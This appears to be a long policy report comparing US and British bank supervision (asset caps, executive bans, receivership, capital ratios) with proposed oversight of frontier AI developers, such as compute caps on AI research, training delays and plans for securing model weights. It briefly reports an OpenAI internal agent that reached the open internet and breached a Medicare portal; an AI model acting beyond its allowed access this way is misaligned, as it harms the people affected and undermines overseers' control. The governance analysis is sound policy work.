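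The autonomy of agents is most closely connected to the incidents of 2026. A cap on OpenAI's chips or customers would not have prevented the Medicare breach, but a limit on which internal agents could reach the open internet might have. However, autonomy has no standard unit. A supervisor could limit the hours an agent works between human approvals, or the money it may spend. The developer could get around these limits by dividing a long job into short ones, or by having an employee approve hundreds of actions an hour without reading them.

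The last candidate is a developer's internal use of computing power and AI models for AI research. This research makes future models more capable, so limiting it would delay many dangers at once, but would not make existing models safer.

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that AI developers use no more than 15% of their compute for research that improves capabilities. In its example of an unrestricted company, such research takes 64%. A developer under the cap would log every job on its chips, classify each as capabilities research or something else, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap starting in January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, by a year.

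This is the most developed proposal of the five, but classifying research would be difficult. Work on making a model follow instructions can make it both safer and more useful, and a company under a cap would have an incentive to call that work safety research. Larsen and Dean would count any work that improves capabilities at all toward the cap, but they concede that there are many edge cases. In a longer version of the proposal, Dean and Larsen (2026) argue that a company determined to cheat could get past basic auditing, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points, a company that reported 15% might be using 21%.

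Unlike an asset cap, a percentage limit also leaves room for growth. TD can't hold more than $434 billion in its American subsidiaries, however well it does elsewhere. A developer under a 15% limit could do twice as much research if it doubled its stock of chips.

TD can grow in Canada without adding to its American balance sheet, and its American supervisor doesn't object. But an AI developer could train a model in a foreign data centre, or on chips it rented through another company, and bring home the finished file. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could evade nearly any limit on its research by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody monitors. An AI supervisor would therefore need to inspect a developer's chips worldwide, including rented ones.

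### Better algorithms under a fixed cap

Even a compute cap that nobody evaded would become looser over time, because researchers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power. If these improvements halved the necessary compute every year, a developer limited to 10^26 operations per training run could, after three years and with the same reported compute, train a model that would have needed 8 × 10^26 operations at the start.

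To keep capability constant under that assumption, the supervisor would have to halve the cap every year. This is far steeper than the 7% annual cuts that TD would face as punishment for missing a deadline. The supervisor would also need to know how fast algorithms were improving. Developers understand this better than outsiders and would have a reason to understate it. A limit on research compute would partly restrain algorithmic progress, because researchers need chips to test new algorithms. But they can also get more from each experiment, particularly if AI helps to design it.

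Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, suggests a waiting period of 60 to 90 days after a developer trains a significantly more capable model, during which the developer should not be able to use it to improve later models. An agency could lengthen the period. A supervisor could check the training date in the company's records, though a company might avoid the wait by releasing a series of small updates and calling none of them significant.

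The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has tried to compare these limits. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that such a waiting period would delay full automation of AI research by about two months if it started in January 2027 and covered every improvement, however small. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, two of the group's members, posting as elifland and romeo (2026), rate compute caps as about equal to waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. These figures come from a model of a process that nobody has yet observed, and the forecasters are highly uncertain about them.

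### Anthropic's training delay

In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. The company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as intended. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the decision and that Anthropic would wait longer if necessary.

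Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But in Lifland's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which he thinks is a slight underestimate. The effect is small mainly because Anthropic did not stop its other research. Its staff can keep improving algorithms and running experiments while they wait, and the postponed run can use whatever they learn.

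Anthropic also adopted an experimental rule that it will wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on better models. Lifland estimates that if the company kept the rule while AI was rapidly accelerating its own development, it would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks. That is several times the effect of the six-week training delay, because the rule would apply to each new model and would slow the research itself.

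The training delay may still have been worthwhile. If Anthropic improves its security before it trains the model, the weights will be harder to steal, even if this delays the model by only a few days. An asset cap works in the same way, since the supervisor mainly wants the bank to fix its problems before it takes on more business.

But the delay was voluntary. Anthropic chose the standard it had to meet and will decide whether it has met it. It could have resumed early if a competitor had pulled ahead. Wells Fargo, by contrast, stayed under the cap for more than six years after it missed its original date for an outside review. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had already objected to relying on individual companies' decisions to slow down. He told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier".

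A supervisor could have made Anthropic's delay much more like an asset cap by naming the faults in security and alignment and forbidding pretraining until an outside reviewer confirmed they were fixed. It could have imposed the same condition on any competitor with the same faults, so that Anthropic would not fall behind by fixing its own. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous training runs as well as releases.

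## Removing managers and directors

American bank supervisors can remove a person from a bank and bar them from the industry for life. They use this power dozens of times a year, mostly against former employees who stole or lied, and rarely against the people who run large banks. No AI authority has a similar power over a developer's managers.

### What a supervisor has to prove

The removal statute, 12 U.S.C. 1818(e), requires a supervisor to show three things, according to the text on govinfo:

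- The person broke a law, an order or a written agreement, took part in an unsafe or unsound practice, or breached a duty to act in the bank's interests.
- As a result, the bank suffered a loss or other damage, or probably will; or its depositors' interests suffered or could suffer; or the person gained.
- The conduct involved personal dishonesty, or showed "willful or continuing disregard" for the bank's safety or soundness.

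Suppose a chief executive lets a bank lend heavily at fixed rates without working out what a rate rise would cost. The lending may be an unsafe practice, and a probable loss satisfies the second test. But if the chief executive never understood the danger, the supervisor will struggle to meet the third test. It would have a much better case if the chief executive had ignored three written warnings from the bank's risk manager.

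As with a cease-and-desist order, the supervisor serves the person with written charges and an administrative judge holds a hearing. The judge recommends a decision, the agency makes the final decision, and the person can appeal to a federal court. If the bank or its depositors need protection in the meantime, the agency can suspend the person at once, although a court can lift the suspension. The FDIC's *Removal, Prohibition, and Suspension Actions* reserves suspension for extreme cases, such as an immediate threat to a bank.

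A ban covers every insured bank and credit union, as well as jobs at the banking agencies. It lasts until the authorities agree in writing to relax it, and knowingly violating it is a crime. According to Bank Director, people in the industry call it the "death penalty". A Senate bill written after the bank failures of 2023 would have made it easier to ban senior executives, but it never became law.

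### Who gets banned

In the year to September 2025, the OCC issued 40 removal or prohibition orders and took 25 formal actions against banks (Treasury OIG, the Treasury's inspector general, 2026). The FDIC took 36 removal and prohibition actions in 2025. The person consented in 32 of them, and the other four were notices that the FDIC intended to seek a ban (GAO, *Financial Audit*, 2026).

These totals do not separate executives from tellers, but individual cases suggest that the usual targets are low-level employees. In September 2025 the OCC took no new action against any bank but banned five former bank employees, two of whom had stolen more than $40,000 from cash machines (GRC Report's *OCC's September Enforcement Actions Put the Spotlight on Bank Staff Misconduct*). Lin and Menand (2022) found that the Federal Reserve mostly used its removal power to stop low-level employees whom banks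 had already fired from working at other banks. They found no case of the Fed using it against a senior executive of a major bank. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Banker Removal Power* (2021) describes a junior SunTrust employee whose ban did not change the bank's management or practices.

The third test probably explains much of this pattern, because theft is dishonest by definition and bad management usually isn't. Supervisors do ban executives, but often at small banks and after the damage is done. In June 2026, for example, the OCC banned the former chief executive of the First National Bank of Lindsay, which had failed in October 2024 (Traders Union's *OCC issues June enforcement actions, ends Bank of America order*). He had pleaded guilty to bank fraud.

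Lin and Menand argue that Congress never intended supervisors to use the removal power mainly on junior staff. They say Congress saw bank executives as having duties to the public, and that removing those who manage badly fills gaps that rules and shareholders leave.

### John Stumpf and the Wells Fargo executives

The most prominent exception is John Stumpf, who was chief executive of Wells Fargo when the scandal over its fake accounts broke in September 2016. In January 2020 the OCC (2020) announced that he had consented to a lifetime ban and a $17.5 million penalty. He had retired in October 2016, according to Reg Report's *Wells Fargo former CEO fined $17.5 million, barred from bank, action shows* (2020), so the order, which came more than three years later, did not remove him from a post. He had already given up about $41 million in unvested shares and returned about $28 million in pay,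 according to BankersOnline's *Former Wells Fargo CEO banned and fined $17.5M* (2020).

On the day it announced Stumpf's settlement, the OCC charged five other former executives. The table compares what the OCC first sought, as listed in SWFI's *Ex-CEO of Wells Fargo Banned and Forced to Pay $17 Million*, with what it eventually got. A personal cease-and-desist order sets rules for someone's conduct in any future banking job but doesn't ban that person from taking one.

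| Executive | Role | What the OCC sought in 2020 | What it ordered in January 2025 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of retail banking | Ban and $25 million | Settled earlier | Ban and $17 million |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Chief risk officer for retail banking | Ban and $5 million | Ban and $10 million | No ban, no fine |
| James Strother | General counsel | Personal order and $5 million | Settled earlier | $3.5 million |
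| David Julian and Paul McLinko | Heads of audit | Personal orders and $2.5 million in total | Personal orders and $8.5 million in total | $150,000 in total |

Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko contested the charges. After a 38-day hearing, the administrative judge made his recommendations in December 2022, and the head of the OCC decided the cases more than two years later, according to the OCC (2025). All three appealed and then settled. Russ Anderson settled in October 2025 (Law360, *Claudia Russ Anderson v. OCC*, 2025), nearly six years after the charges and nine years after the scandal broke. She had retired by then, but she may work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of her settlement order.

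American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0* reports that defending the three in the Wells Fargo cases may have cost more than $100 million, which the bank's insurance paid. One of Russ Anderson's lawyers called the OCC's in-house process the most unfair he had ever experienced. The judge, by then retired, replied that the defendants could argue their case to him, then to the head of the OCC, and then to a federal appeals court. He guessed that the OCC had settled because it expected to lose on appeal. But in September 2025 another appeals court had upheld bans and $250,000 fines that the OCC imposed through the same process (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). The change of administration explains the settlement at least as well, since Banking Dive notes that other agencies were also retreating from penalties imposed under President Biden.

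The OCC still maintains that every case was justified. It collected more than $43 million from the executives and kept its bans on Stumpf and Tolstedt. Tolstedt also pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination and received three years of probation, including six months of home confinement.

The OCC based part of its case against Russ Anderson on its own examinations. It alleged that in 2015 she told examiners that nobody lost their job for missing sales goals, and that she had a memo edited to remove information about dismissals.

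### Choosing managers without proving misconduct

Supervisors can also influence who runs a bank without proving that anyone did anything wrong. Under 12 U.S.C. 1831i, a troubled bank must notify its supervisor at least 30 days before it appoints a director or senior executive. The supervisor can reject the candidate for lack of competence, experience, character or integrity. A bank generally counts as troubled if its composite CAMELS rating is 4 or 5. Only 57 insured institutions had ratings that low in September 2025, according to GAO's figures.

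If a bank becomes significantly undercapitalised, its supervisor can order it to dismiss directors and senior executives who had been in office for more than 180 days when it became undercapitalised. To get their jobs back, they must show that they would materially strengthen the bank. A cease-and-desist order can also require a bank to hire qualified officers, subject to the supervisor's approval.

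Negotiated changes can be much faster than contested removals. When the Fed announced Wells Fargo's asset cap in February 2018, it also said that the bank would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. The Fed did not have to prove that any of the four had been dishonest.

### The British Senior Managers Regime

Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which has applied to banks since March 2016, establishes who is responsible before anything goes wrong. People need the regulators' approval before taking senior roles, and each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities. The bank must also assign certain duties to named people, so that no one can shift responsibility to someone else after a failure.

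If the bank breaks a rule in a manager's area, the regulators can penalise the manager by showing that he or she did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. They don't have to prove dishonesty. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but dropped the idea before the regime began.

The case of TSB, a British retail bank, is probably more relevant to AI than the Wells Fargo scandal, because it involved a technical failure in a complicated system. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system, which failed badly and left many customers unable to use their accounts properly. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, the bank's former chief information officer, £81,620 for not doing enough to check that the main supplier was ready. The regulator was able to identify the executive responsible, but the fine came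 five years after the failure and was modest for a senior banker.

### Whether anyone can remove an AI executive

The AI laws in the European Union, California and New York don't let officials remove a developer's managers, and neither did the export powers that the Commerce Department used against Fable 5. Some general laws could be used against an AI executive. The US Securities and Exchange Commission can ask a court to bar a person who has committed securities fraud from running a public company, and British courts can disqualify an unfit company director for up to 15 years. These laws might apply to an executive who lied to investors about a model's safety, but they would be much harder to use against one who told the truth and released a dangerous model after careless testing.

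A developer's own board can remove its managers, but it may find the power hard to use. OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Nearly all of the company's employees then threatened to leave, and within five days OpenAI had agreed to bring him back. Most of the directors who had dismissed him lost their seats.

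### Licensed safety officers and named executives

Thomas (2026), in *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI*, suggests making individuals answerable for safety evaluations. Each developer would appoint safety officers, who would sit on a committee with their counterparts from other companies and could raise concerns directly with the board of a new self-regulatory organisation. The officers who approve safety evaluations might also need a licence from that organisation. The licence would make them personally accountable, and they could keep it when they changed jobs.

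Licensing could matter most when an officer is under pressure to approve a release. Apollo Research received an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 only 12 days before its launch and gave no formal assessment. A licensed officer at the developer would have had to decide whether the remaining evidence was good enough to sign the approval. If the officer refused and the company dismissed them, their licence would still be valid at a competitor.

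Thomas's list of sanctions does not include removing managers. It runs from extra testing and stricter monitoring to substantial fines and the suspension of a model. He also doesn't say when an officer would lose a licence. FINRA, the body he uses as a template, can bar individual brokers from the industry, so an AI version could presumably have a similar power.

Developers have begun to name people responsible for safety. Anthropic created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer in 2023 to oversee its main safety policy. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI asks developers to allocate responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the company. In both cases the company chooses the people, and no supervisor can reject them.

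OpenAI's breach of the Medicare portal shows what a British-style rule might add. Nothing on the public record suggests that any executive was dishonest or wilfully ignored the danger, so the case would probably not meet a test like the American one. Under the British approach, OpenAI would have named in advance one executive responsible for containing its internal agents and another responsible for notifying victims. A supervisor could then have asked the second executive why, after documenting the breach, the company took 29 days to send an email.

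### Personal accountability and its risks

Shareholders bear most of a fine on a company, while the executive who took the risk may keep the bonus. An executive might accept a large corporate fine to release a model before a competitor, but would be more reluctant to risk a lifetime ban from the industry. Personal fines alone would be a weaker deterrent than a ban, because some founders of AI companies are so rich that $17.5 million would make little difference to them.

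If the law held only safety officers responsible, a chief executive could overrule one and leave that person to take the blame, and few good people would want the job. The law should therefore also hold the chief executive and whoever can order a release responsible. But managers who fear for their careers may tell examiners less.

AI expertise is scarcer than banking expertise. A bank that loses its chief executive can recruit from thousands of other banks, while only a handful of companies have trained a frontier model. Removing a leading researcher could hurt safety work as well as the product, and the researcher might move to a developer abroad. A supervisor could reduce these risks by limiting what the person may decide, for example by letting a chief scientist continue research but not approve releases.

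Founders are harder to remove than hired managers. Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta, so he could lose the title of chief executive and still choose the board. Banking law deals with this by barring banned bankers from voting for a bank's directors. An AI law would need the same rule, and it would also have to define which companies the ban covered. A ban is easy to apply in banking because banks have charters, but a banned AI executive could start a small company that did not yet count as a frontier developer.

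The most serious objection is that the power could be used for political ends. Thomas points out that the president can now dismiss the heads of independent agencies at will, so he could press any agency with this power to use it against executives he disliked. In August 2025 President Trump publicly demanded the resignation of Lip-Bu Tan, chief executive of the chipmaker Intel, over his business ties to China. Trump had no legal power to remove Tan, who kept his job. Anthropic's leaders had quarrelled with the administration over military uses of AI before the Fable 5 order. An official with the power to remove them under a vague standard could have threatened them personally.

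The procedures in banking law would offer some protection, but even an executive who eventually won could spend years fighting the case, as Russ Anderson did. Suspensions would be especially open to abuse because they take effect before a hearing. An AI statute could require a judge to approve each suspension. It could also begin by allowing bans only on narrow grounds, such as knowingly lying to an examiner or defying an order that a court had upheld. These grounds are easier to prove than bad management and harder for a president to stretch. They would not cover an honest but reckless chief executive, so the supervisor would have to deal with such a person through orders to the company.

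## Closing an institution

When American authorities close a bank, its shareholders usually lose everything and its top managers lose control, but most customers can still use their money the next business day. The bank's accounts and loans continue at other institutions. If the authorities closed an AI developer in the same way, its most dangerous models could also stay in use at another organization.

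### How a bank closes

The OCC or state agency that chartered a bank normally decides when to close it. That agency appoints the FDIC as receiver, which gives the FDIC all the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers. The FDIC can also appoint itself receiver to limit losses to the deposit insurance fund, but seldom does.

The U.S. Code's *Insurance Funds* section lists 13 grounds for receivership. Most are financial, such as the bank owing more than it owns or being likely to run out of cash for withdrawals. Others concern conduct, such as defying a final cease-and-desist order or refusing to show an examiner the bank's records, and apply even to a solvent bank.

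Under 12 USC 203, the OCC can appoint a conservator without giving the bank prior notice or a hearing. A conservator runs the bank rather than winding it up. The bank then has 20 days to sue, or 30 days if the FDIC appoints itself.

Once a bank is critically undercapitalised, the lowest of the five capital categories, its supervisor has 90 days to appoint a receiver or conservator, or explain in writing why another course would be better. The FDIC must agree to the alternative, and the supervisor must renew the decision every 90 days. According to the FDIC's enforcement manual, the supervisor must close the bank if its average capital is still that low during the calendar quarter that begins 270 days after it entered the category. The only exception is for a solvent bank that is clearly recovering, and the heads of the supervisor and the FDIC must both certify that they do not expect it to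 fail.

### Sale, bridge bank and payout

The FDIC secretly starts looking for a buyer while the bank is still open, to avoid starting a run. The FDIC's *Depository Institution Resolutions Handbook* describes how its staff collect the bank's records, value a sample of its assets and let approved bidders study the bank in an online data room before submitting sealed bids. The process takes up to 90 days when a bank is slowly running out of capital, and much less during a run.

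The FDIC usually sells a failed bank to a healthy one, which takes over the deposits and some or all of the assets. If the FDIC needs more time, it can move the business into a bridge bank, a temporary bank whose directors it appoints. If neither works, it pays each depositor directly, up to $250,000 per type of account, and sells the assets itself.

The FDIC must choose the option that costs the insurance fund least. Suppose a failed bank has assets worth $850 million and deposits of $900 million, of which $800 million are insured. In a payout, the FDIC pays the insured depositors and takes over their claims on the bank. It then shares the $850 million with the uninsured depositors in proportion to what each is owed. Before expenses, the FDIC recovers about $756 million and loses $44 million, and the uninsured depositors lose nearly $6 million.

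Now suppose another bank offers to take all the assets and all the deposits if the FDIC pays it $40 million. The buyer accepts a $10 million shortfall because it wants the customers. This bid saves the fund $4 million compared with a payout, so the FDIC must prefer it. The uninsured depositors lose nothing.

A receiver also has powers that a bankruptcy trustee lacks. It decides creditors' claims itself, although they can sue if it rejects them. Courts generally can't halt its sales. It can cancel burdensome contracts, and it can stop suppliers from using the bank's failure as grounds to cancel theirs.

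### The sale of First Republic

First Republic, a San Francisco bank for wealthy customers, had $212.6 billion of assets at the end of 2022. About two thirds of its deposits were uninsured. It had also made many long-term, low-rate mortgages, which lost market value when interest rates rose.

The run on First Republic began after Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. On 16 March, 11 large banks deposited $30 billion at First Republic to restore confidence, and withdrawals slowed. On 24 April the bank disclosed that it had lost more than $100 billion of deposits in the first quarter, and withdrawals sped up again.

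On Friday 28 April, the FDIC and California's bank regulator cut the bank's CAMELS rating from 3 to 5, the worst grade. This removed one of the bank's last sources of cash. According to the FDIC's review of the failure, the downgrade effectively ended the bank's ability to borrow from the Federal Reserve's emergency lending facility.

Officials sought bids over the weekend, as Fortune (2023) reported. Early on Monday 1 May, California closed the bank and appointed the FDIC as receiver, and the FDIC sold most of it to JPMorgan Chase. The bank's 84 branches opened that day as branches of JPMorgan.

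JPMorgan took on $92 billion of deposits, insured and uninsured, and acquired $173 billion of loans and $30 billion of securities, according to the ABA Banking Journal. The deposits included the $30 billion from the large banks. JPMorgan did not take on First Republic's corporate debt or preferred shares. The FDIC agreed to cover 80% of losses on First Republic's home loans for seven years and on its commercial loans for five. It also lent JPMorgan $50 billion, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *FDIC Announces that JPMorgan Chase Assumes All Deposits of Failed First Republic*.

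The FDIC first estimated the cost to the insurance fund at $13 billion. It later raised the estimate to $15.6 billion, mainly because insured deposits had grown since 13 April, the date of the figures that bidders used. The revised estimate is nearly 7% of the bank's $232.9 billion in assets at the end of March. Banks pay for the fund through premiums.

The 90-day deadline never applied to First Republic Bank. The FDIC OIG's *Material Loss Review of First Republic Bank* (2023) found that the bank counted as well capitalised at every examination because the capital measures did not reflect the fall in the market value of its loans. The reviewers recommended that the FDIC consider triggers for mandatory action that do not depend on capital. An AI supervisor would need such triggers from the start, because a well-funded developer can still be unable to keep its models secure.

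### Living wills

The FDIC could sell First Republic in a weekend partly because the bank was fairly simple. Closing a group that trades in dozens of countries would be much harder. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 therefore requires the largest bank holding companies to write resolution plans, or "living wills", showing how they could go through bankruptcy quickly without seriously damaging the financial system. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC review the plans.

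The eight largest American banking groups have all planned for the parent company to go bankrupt while its banks and other subsidiaries stay open. This protects customers, but it works only if the parent can absorb the losses and the subsidiaries can function without it. Each group must therefore know which subsidiary employs which staff and owns which computer systems.

The FDIC also requires plans from insured banks with at least $50 billion of assets. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog (2026), in 2025 the FDIC cut the requirements to what it would need to sell a bank over a weekend or run it briefly. For 2026 it planned to test how fast banks could fill a data room for bidders, with about 30 days' notice. That speed mattered in the failures of 2023, and a written plan can't prove that a bank can work that fast.

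A good plan for closing a bank makes the threat of closure more believable. If closing a bank would wreck the economy, its managers can expect a rescue and have less reason to obey their supervisor. Supervisors can therefore restrict even a healthy bank if its plan is weak. In December 2016 the Fed and the FDIC barred Wells Fargo from setting up new international banking entities or buying non-bank companies until it improved its plan, which it did within months.

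It is doubtful that the plans would work for the biggest banks. Swiss authorities had one for Credit Suisse in March 2023, but instead arranged a state-supported takeover by its rival UBS. No authority has yet used the plan for any of the eight American groups.

### Three ways to close an AI developer

Closing a bank protects its depositors, keeps wages and bill payments moving, and prevents panic about other banks. All three require the bank's services to keep running. Closing an AI developer would mainly protect people outside the company, such as the potential victims of a cyberattack or an engineered disease, and might require stopping services that its customers may depend on.

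"Closing" could mean any of three acts, and an authority could do one without the others.

| Act | What happens | What it leaves in place | Could the authority reverse it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending the company | The company stops trading, and its staff and assets go elsewhere | Its models and its researchers' knowledge | Hardly, once the staff have left |
| Withdrawing a model from service | Users lose access | The weights, and any copies outside the developer's control | Yes, quickly |
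| Securing or deleting the weights | An authority takes custody of the files or has them destroyed | Any copy it did not find | Custody yes, deletion no |

The Commerce Department's action against Fable 5 led Anthropic to withdraw the model, but Anthropic kept the weights and could restore it as soon as the department agreed. Deletion also has a precedent, though on a much smaller scale. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models it had built from users' photos without proper consent.

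Closing the company makes the most sense when its managers can't be trusted with any dangerous model, for example because they keep defying orders. But its researchers could take what they know to a competitor or another country. *Who Can Say No?* (2026), which proposes supervising developers through contracts, warns that a laboratory facing a costly stop could restructure or move its work beyond the reach of those contracts.

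Competitors would also keep operating. The forum essay *A frontier AI company should shut down* argues that a company should close voluntarily anyway, because this would show governments that it took the danger seriously and might make other developers more willing to cooperate. A forced closure would be a weaker signal of the company's concern. It would reduce the total danger only if the supervisor held the remaining companies to the same standard.

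### Open weights and stolen weights

If a developer has published a model's weights, all three acts come too late. Thousands of people may have copies that run without the developer's help. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) notes that a developer that releases or leaks weights effectively can't decommission the systems others build with them. An authority could order platforms and cloud companies to stop hosting the model. That would make casual use harder but would do little to stop a criminal group with its own chips.

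Bank supervisors rarely face permanent losses. Closing a bank too late can cost the deposit insurance fund billions, but the fund can rebuild itself from later premiums.

A theft creates almost the same problem, except that at first only the thief has the copy. Closing the victim company would not affect that copy, and would scatter the people best able to recognise the stolen model's output and explain its weaknesses. If the model were good at hacking, withdrawing it from customers could also backfire, because the thief could still use it to find software flaws while network defenders could not. The authorities should secure the remaining copies against a second theft and keep at least one so that investigators can study what the thief has.

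### Models that hospitals and governments depend on

A supervisor might find that a model can help users design pathogens while hundreds of hospitals use it to summarise patients' records. Withdrawing the model immediately would remove the danger from the public service but might delay treatment. The 90 minutes that Anthropic got in the Fable 5 case would be far too little time for a hospital to test a replacement.

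*Deployment Corrections* (2023), a plan for responding to incidents with frontier models, suggests that developers prepare a substitute, such as an earlier version of the model, especially where safety depends on the service. It also recommends contracts that let the developer restrict access in an emergency. The substitute would have to be ready in advance, because a hospital can't safely wait until an outage to find out whether the old model misreads its drug lists.

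If no substitute were good enough, an authority could use something like a bridge bank. A temporary operator would run the model under close monitoring, only for approved hospitals and agencies, until those users could switch to a substitute. The operator would need chips, which the developer might have been renting from a cloud company it had stopped paying. A receiver's power to keep suppliers from ending their contracts would help, as long as the receiver had money to pay them.

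### A developer inside a conglomerate

Google DeepMind is part of Alphabet, which also runs a search engine, an email service and a large cloud business. Closing Alphabet over a fault in one model would be far out of proportion, so nobody would believe a threat to do it. Withdrawing the model would be possible but complicated, because Google builds its models into many of its products.

Living wills for banks usually let the parent fail while the subsidiaries survive. With Google, a supervisor would instead want to shut or isolate the AI unit while the parent kept running. That would be practical only if the unit's models, staff and computers could be separated from the rest of the company. A supervisor could require Google to show this in advance, as bank supervisors do with complicated groups. But separation is expensive, and Google might have to duplicate systems that it now shares. Keeping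 a list of every product that uses a model, with a tested replacement for each model, would probably provide most of the benefit at a lower cost.

### A bankrupt developer

Character Technologies, which runs the chatbot service Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026. It had more than $50 million of debt and planned to auction its assets, starting with a $20 million bid from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. Google had already hired the company's founders and licensed its technology (McKim, 2026, *What this bankruptcy says about AI startups*). The company was not a frontier developer, but the same bankruptcy law would apply to one.

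Bankruptcy law aims mainly to pay creditors and, where possible, to save the business. Creditors want a failed AI developer's model weights to go to the highest bidder, and ordinary bankruptcy law does not require the court to consider whether that bidder can keep them secure. The government can block some foreign buyers on national security grounds, but it has no comparable way to block an American buyer that is careless about security.

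It may be unclear what the failed company owns. Lowenstein Sandler, a law firm, notes that a company often controls only its own additions to an AI model. Another firm, Baker Donelson, explains that the law usually protects weights as trade secrets, if at all. That protection depends on the company having taken reasonable steps to keep them secret, and companies in trouble have often cut spending on security. A failing developer's weights may therefore be easiest to steal just before a receiver arrives.

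An AI developer could go bankrupt because its model caused a disaster. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) estimated that a sudden liability of about $20 billion would probably bankrupt several AI start-ups and leave their victims only partly paid. Some developers have since become much more valuable, so it would now take a larger liability to bankrupt them. If a smaller developer's model caused the disaster, the court might have to sell that model to compensate the victims.

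Deleting the weights would destroy what might be the company's most valuable asset, and creditors would probably demand compensation from the government. A statute could reduce this conflict by stating in advance that a safety order ranks ahead of creditors' claims on a model. Lenders would then charge developers more, especially those with poor security.

### Proposals for winding down models and developers

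Existing proposals mostly plan for switching off a model. *Deployment Corrections* suggests fallback models and discusses compensating customers for an outage. The *Standards Profile* recommends that developers keep large training runs in specific data centres and have a direct line to the operators, who could shut down the hardware immediately.

SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to be able to shut them down fully. The requirement covered only copies under the developer's control, and developers would have had to consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, now proposes a federal "residual emergency authority" for threats that existing standards don't cover, with prompt review by a court.

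None of these four would determine who takes charge of the weights if the developer fails. Anthropic has promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. A plan for its failure would have to cover what happens to the weights after that.

### Borrowing from bank resolution

The FDIC's continuity planning would transfer well to AI developers. Each developer could keep an up-to-date list of its critical customers and the fallback model for each, and set aside enough money to run essential services for a few months. The supervisor could test the plan as the FDIC tests data rooms, giving the developer 30 days' notice and then having it move a sample of customers to their fallback models.

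The FDIC's first task at a closed bank is to take possession of its premises, records and assets. A receiver could do the same at an AI developer, but this would take more preparation. The receiver would need to control the weights, backups, passwords and records of who had used them, ideally before anyone knew it was coming, because an employee could copy a model in far less time than it takes to sell a bank. The developer would need to maintain a list of every copy, including those on rented servers. Even then, the receiver could confirm that it had deleted the listed copies, but could not rule out others.

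The FDIC prefers to sell a failing bank to a healthier competitor, but this would work much less well for an AI developer. First Republic was losing the deposits that funded its mortgages, while JPMorgan, which bought it, had enough funding to hold them until the borrowers repaid. A model that can help someone make a pathogen could still do so on a competitor's servers. A sale could reduce the risk if the seller's main fault was bad security and the buyer had excellent security, but the buyer would also gain research that might help it build more powerful models sooner.

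An AI receiver would also need a different rule for choosing among bids. The FDIC has to minimise the cost to its deposit insurance fund, and a similar rule for AI would favour whoever planned to use the model most profitably. The receiver should be able to reject every bid and keep the weights in secure storage, even if creditors would make more from a sale.

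## What a finding rests on: capital ratios, stress tests and AI evaluations

A bank can go to court to challenge an order to stop a practice, shrink or close, so the supervisor needs a finding that a judge will accept. For the harshest measures, that finding is often a number such as a capital ratio. An AI supervisor would have to rely largely on evaluations. These can prove that a model did something dangerous, but they are much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Nobody has agreed how bad a result must be before an authority acts.

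### What a capital ratio measures

A capital ratio shows roughly how much a bank could lose before its creditors lost anything, but the figure depends on what the accounts count as a loss. Suppose a bank has put $40 billion into long-term US Treasury bonds, which add nothing to its risk-weighted assets. Interest rates then rise, so new bonds pay more and buyers will pay only 85% of the original price for the old ones.

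| | As reported | With bonds at market price |
|---|---|---|
| Cash | $10bn | $10bn |
| Business loans | $50bn | $50bn |
| Treasury bonds | $40bn | $34bn |
| Total assets | $100bn | $94bn |
| Deposits | $92bn | $92bn |
| Capital | $8bn | $2bn |
| Capital as a share of risk-weighted assets | 16% | 4% |
| Capital as a share of all assets | 8% | 2.1% |

American rules let a bank leave the fall in price out of its accounts if it intends to hold the bonds until the Treasury repays them. This bank looks very strong on its reported figures, but at market prices it would be significantly undercapitalised and its supervisor would have to intervene.

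The rule is reasonable because a bank that holds the bonds until they mature will get all its money back. But it can only do that if depositors leave their money in. If they withdrew $30 billion, the bank would use up its cash and have to raise the other $20 billion by selling bonds that had cost it about $23.5 billion, losing about $3.5 billion. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, was in this position at the end of 2022. Its unrealised losses on such bonds, about $15 billion, nearly equalled its capital, yet it reported a common equity ratio of about 12%.

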